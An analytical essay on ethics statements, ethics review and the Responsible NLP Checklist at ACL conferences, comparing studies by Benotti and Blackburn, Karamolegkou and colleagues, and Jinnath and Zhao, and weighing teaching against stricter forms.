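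Four out of five flagged papers at EMNLP 2024 still went without an ethics review, even though the chairs cite ARR's guidance in their entry. The share of flagged papers that were reviewed rose to 59% at ACL 2025 and was 50% at EACL 2026. Reviewers may have become more careful, or the chairs may have let more papers through, but the totals don't show which.

The ethics review workload keeps growing. ACL's organisers report 12,148 submissions in *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) and thank 171 ethics reviewers, but they don't say how many papers reviewers flagged. If 4% of submissions needed a full review, that would be nearly 490 papers, or about three for each ethics reviewer.

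Anyone who repeats Benotti and Blackburn's comparison on a recent conference will need to know which papers an ethics reviewer read. In 2021 most flagged papers got some kind of ethics review, so counting every flagged paper as reviewed caused limited error. At ACL 2024, six out of seven papers counted this way would have had no ethics review.

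## Whether ethics statements become a formality, and what the authors proposed

Ethics reviewers read only a small share of submissions, so most authors decide for themselves whether to write an ethics section and what to put in it. Benotti and Blackburn report that many of their colleagues would rather not write one. Some doubted they could do it well, because they were computer scientists who knew nothing about ethics or because their English was good enough for technical writing but not for discussing benefits and harms. Others thought the sections wasted research time, since everything had already been said or there was nothing serious to say. When one researcher asked a supervisor about it, the supervisor laughed. Some theorists saw no ethical issues in their work.

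Benotti and Blackburn reply mostly by pointing to the four ethics sections they admired. These examples are a fair answer to people who think there is nothing to say, but they are less useful to someone who lacks the training or the English and needs help with a draft.

### The template worry

Benotti and Blackburn worry most about disclaimers. They think it may be worth telling readers that a review board classed a project as low risk, but they fear that supervisors will start teaching new PhD students to write the ethics section by formula, along with the abstract and the acknowledgements. Authors would then learn nothing from writing it.

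Some disclaimers report facts, such as a board's decision, while others rest on the authors' judgement, for example that the work raises no issues beyond those of established applications. Such judgements seem more worrying, because readers can't check them and they are easy to get wrong. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 80 papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking and defending language systems, and found that 41 didn't discuss ethics at all. Some authors wrote that nobody could misuse the defences they had built, while another team warned that attackers could study its defence to find a way around it.

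Benotti and Blackburn don't explain why they doubt compulsory ethics sections, but the worry about templates suggests a reason. An author who has to fill a section and has nothing to say will probably borrow someone else's wording. The doubt is in slight tension with their hope that ethics review educates authors, since review at ACL 2021 also sometimes forced authors to add text. The two views are compatible if the useful part of a review is the reviewer's comments on a particular paper, which a general requirement doesn't provide.

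Benotti and Blackburn leave open whether organisers want ethics sections to make researchers reflect on their work or to show that they follow the community's norms. The difference matters for disclaimers, because two sentences about board approval and fair pay are adequate as a record of compliance but almost worthless as reflection. Benotti and Blackburn deliberately offer no "cut-and-dried solutions", but suggest that researchers track the different types of section at later conferences.

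### Disclaimers in 2022 and 2023

Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, did this on a larger scale. They built EthiCon, a collection of 1,580 ethics statements, 480 from 2022 and 1,100 from 2023, and sorted them into five classes:

- general disclaimers
- lists of ethical concerns
- lists of actions the authors took to avoid ethical problems
- lists of suggestions for avoiding them
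- miscellaneous statements, which combine the other classes

Two annotators did the sorting, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually call that level of agreement substantial.

Disclaimers were the most common class in 2023, the only year for which Karamolegkou and colleagues chart the classes. But they counted each miscellaneous statement under every class it contained, so some of these disclaimers come with a list of concerns. Over a third of the papers named no ethical issue, which is a better measure of how many statements were empty.

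The definitions are too different to compare this with the 20% of sections that answered none of Benotti and Blackburn's questions and conclude that authors had started using a template. In one EthiCon statement, the authors foresee no significant harm and add that their work helps to protect users' privacy. The EthiCon annotators agreed that it contained no ethical concerns, but Benotti and Blackburn would have recorded a benefit, so they would not have called it a disclaimer. Conversely, a statement that covers only a dataset's licence and who annotated it counts as a list of actions in EthiCon, but Benotti and Blackburn would call it a disclaimer.

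The closest figure in the 2022 study is the 43 of 90 sections (48%) that mentioned no harm. "Over a third" looks like a slight improvement on that, but this comparison is also shaky because Karamolegkou and colleagues recorded concerns as keywords such as "bias", whereas Benotti and Blackburn asked who might be harmed and how.

The samples also differ. Karamolegkou and colleagues searched for headings containing "Ethics" or "Ethical", so they would have missed sections called "Broader Impact", which Benotti and Blackburn included. Karamolegkou and colleagues describe the statements as coming from ACL 2022 and ACL 2023, but they retrieved 3,357 articles for 2022, when ACL published 604 long papers, so most of those articles must be something other than ACL long papers. Together, the two studies show that disclaimers were common in 2021 and in 2023, but not whether they were becoming more common.

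Karamolegkou and colleagues also tested whether four openly available language models could identify the concerns automatically, which would make it much easier to track statements over time. The models did fairly well but often missed negation. When given the statement about privacy, three of the four listed privacy or personal data as a concern. Anyone who relied on models like these would undercount the disclaimers.

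EthiCon also helps test the complaint that everything has already been said. The most common concerns in the statements were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact. Karamolegkou and colleagues then surveyed 200 people about their own concerns. Professionals mostly repeated those in the statements, but laypeople raised many that were missing, including isolation, over-dependence and the loss of human creativity. The researchers recruited respondents through social media, mailing lists and other online platforms, so the sample may not represent the public.

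### Compulsory answers at EMNLP 2025

Authors must complete the Responsible NLP Checklist, so it offers a partial test of Benotti and Blackburn's doubt about compulsion. In ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the organisers announced that they would publish the answers with accepted papers. They hoped that authors would think more carefully if their answers were public.

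Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 papers, 23 for each paper, for *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* On the checklist, unlike in an ethics section, authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", then point to a section of the paper or give a short reason. The answers can therefore show how authors respond to a compulsory form, but not how good their ethics sections are.

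Jinnath and Zhao's most striking claim is that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. The question was "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?", and they don't say how the 53% divides between "no" and "not applicable". They report 223 "no" answers among the 1,809 checklists from the main conference, which is only 12%. If the 53% covers everyone who didn't answer "yes", then the answer for more than 700 papers, or about 41%, must have been "not applicable".

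An author who has proved something about a grammar formalism could answer "not applicable" in good faith. In its checklist instructions, ACL Rolling Review tells authors that it expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, and encourages them to discuss risks if they see a path to an application. But "not applicable" is also the easiest answer because it requires no explanation, so an author who believes that theoretical work raises no ethical issues can now say so by ticking a box.

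The figure of 47% who apparently answered "yes" may also be too flattering, because Jinnath and Zhao found that some of these authors pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details. They also mention an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Authors who know this have a reason to answer "yes" whenever they can.

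Jinnath and Zhao next looked at 2,074 explanations for answering "no" to any of the questions. They classed 721 as brief (ten words or fewer) and 213 as empty, and reported the combined share as 44.9%. They acknowledge that word count is a crude measure of quality. One of their own example explanations, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would count as brief.

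The empty explanations are harder to excuse, because ACL Rolling Review already asks for a reason with every "no". On the risk question, 17% of the explanations (about 38 papers) were empty. The authors who left them blank had said only that they didn't discuss risks, but Jinnath and Zhao describe them as claiming that their work carries none.

Many checklists also contained contradictions. An author might answer that the team had used no datasets, code or models, and then that it had documented them. Jinnath and Zhao report contradictions in 6% of all checklists in their abstract, but in the body they report them in 281 of the 1,809 main-conference checklists (15.5%) and 18.1% of those from Findings. They don't explain the 6%, and it doesn't match any part of their breakdown. The higher figures are probably right, since the 15.5% comes with counts.

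Ethics statements become a formality partly because authors are careless, but also because of the forms they fill in. In its guide for authors, ACL Rolling Review admits that its old form was "unnecessarily long and error-prone", because the software could not skip questions that didn't apply.

These results fit Benotti and Blackburn's doubt fairly well. Many authors who had to explain themselves wrote very little, even though they knew the answers would be public. But Jinnath and Zhao didn't compare them with authors who faced no checklist, so they can't show that the requirement achieved nothing.

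### What became of the three suggestions

Benotti and Blackburn think review can educate authors, so they first suggested that organisers let authors ask for an ethics review of their own paper. This would suit researchers who wonder what a computer scientist knows about ethics, because they would get expert comments without being accused of anything. It would also avoid the problem of compulsion.

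There is no sign that the conferences have adopted the proposal for voluntary ethics reviews. ACL Rolling Review's list of submission form fields includes requests for different reviewers but not for an ethics review. In their recommendations, Li and Ducel describe flagging as a job for reviewers and the editors who supervise them. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has capped submissions at the number its reviewers can handle, so organisers might struggle to find people for voluntary ethics reviews. These reviews would also come after the experiments were finished, unlike advice from the standing board that NAACL's programme chairs had in mind.

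Benotti and Blackburn's second suggestion was about the videos that accompany papers in the ACL Anthology. They noticed that almost none of the ACL 2021 videos mentioned ethical considerations, and proposed that later conferences offer optional extra video time to discuss them. Some authors might find talking easier than writing, though probably not those worried about their English. Li and Ducel don't include the idea in their advice to conference chairs, but an individual conference could still have tried it.

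The third suggestion has been the most successful, partly because the work had already begun. The ACL Ethics Committee was building a public reading list, and Benotti and Blackburn urged all ACL members to look at it. Anyone can propose an addition, which the committee discusses before approving. The committee's *Ethics Union Bibliography* is now online, with entries up to 2025 sorted by topics such as bias, crowdsourcing and environmental impact. It includes both the 2022 study and EthiCon. Authors who don't know where to start can find relevant reading there, but only if they choose to look.

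### Teaching or stricter forms

Benotti has since put her effort into teaching. *Understanding Ethics in NLP Authoring and Reviewing* (Benotti, Fort and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-hour tutorial they planned after the Ethics Committee surveyed ACL members about the committee's most urgent tasks. Half of the respondents wanted more resources and places to discuss ethics, and 36% specifically mentioned training materials for authors and reviewers.

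Participants would work in small groups on invented abstracts of questionable research. One sample, adapted from a real study, describes a system that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The groups would ask who could benefit, who could be harmed, whose data the researchers had used and what the consequences of a wrong classification would be. The presenters decided not to record these discussions so people could speak freely. They also planned to point participants to the 2022 study for advice on writing ethics sections.

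A second tutorial, *Navigating Ethical Challenges in NLP* (Benotti, Ducel and colleagues, 2025), followed at ACL 2025 in Vienna. It offered students and researchers practice in deciding when to flag a paper and in writing an ethics section.

Teaching is most likely to help researchers who want to write about ethics but don't know how. Discussing a case study shows them how to find the harms specific to a project, which a template leaves out. Teaching can also reach PhD students before they learn the template, and perhaps early enough for them to change an experiment.

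Li and Ducel decline to offer an ethics checklist because it "would give the false impression that everything is in it", and authors might think their research ethical once they had ticked every box. They would rather authors thought differently about their work and used the ethics section to explain it.

Teaching has limited reach. The 2023 tutorial had room for 100 people, and researchers who consider ethics sections a waste of time are the least likely to sign up. The ACL Ethics Committee also publishes case studies and materials for lecturers, which could reach many more students. But the tutorial descriptions contain only plans, not results, so it remains unclear whether participants go on to write better ethics sections.

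A compulsory form reaches every author, including those who would never attend a tutorial, and it takes them little time. It can also help at the start of a project, since ACL Rolling Review urges authors to read the checklist early, while they can still arrange things like ethics approval. The best evidence for the checklist may be the 47%, compared with only about 8% of long papers at ACL 2021 that had a labelled ethics section mentioning a harm. The figures are far from equivalent, because the 47% is based on authors' own answers and covers discussion anywhere in a paper. But some of the gap could be real progress, and the checklist could have contributed to it.

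The two sides agree more than Li and Ducel's refusal suggests. The ACL Ethics Committee's *Resources* page lists a "Responsible Research Checklist" to help researchers think about their work, and ACL Rolling Review calls its checklist a "point of reflection". Both sides want authors to reflect, but they disagree about how much a form can help.

Jinnath and Zhao want to make the form stricter. Their simplest proposal is to disable follow-up questions when an author has said a topic doesn't apply. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Changelog*, a new form that "finally supports branching" arrived in October 2026. The editors don't mention the study, and "finally" suggests they had wanted the change for some time. The new form should prevent most of the contradictions, but it won't make anyone think harder about risk.

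Jinnath and Zhao also want to ban empty explanations and set a minimum word count. Banning empty explanations is easy and would have caught all 213. A minimum length seems much less useful, because authors can pad a sentence or have software do it. In *ConfReady* (2025), Galarnyk and colleagues describe an AI assistant for completing the checklist. They intend it to help authors reflect, but a similar tool could easily write enough words about risk to meet the minimum for authors who have never considered the risks. Stricter rules for "no" would also give authors another reason to choose "not applicable", which was probably already about three times as common on the risk question. It would make more sense to ask for a reason with that answer too.

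Their most promising proposal is that reviewers look more closely at the checklist answer when a paper doesn't discuss risks. A reviewer, unlike a word count, can tell that "not applicable" is reasonable for a proof about grammars but evasive for a system that screens job applicants. This would take reviewers' time, and they would need the kind of training that Benotti's tutorials offer to know what to look for.
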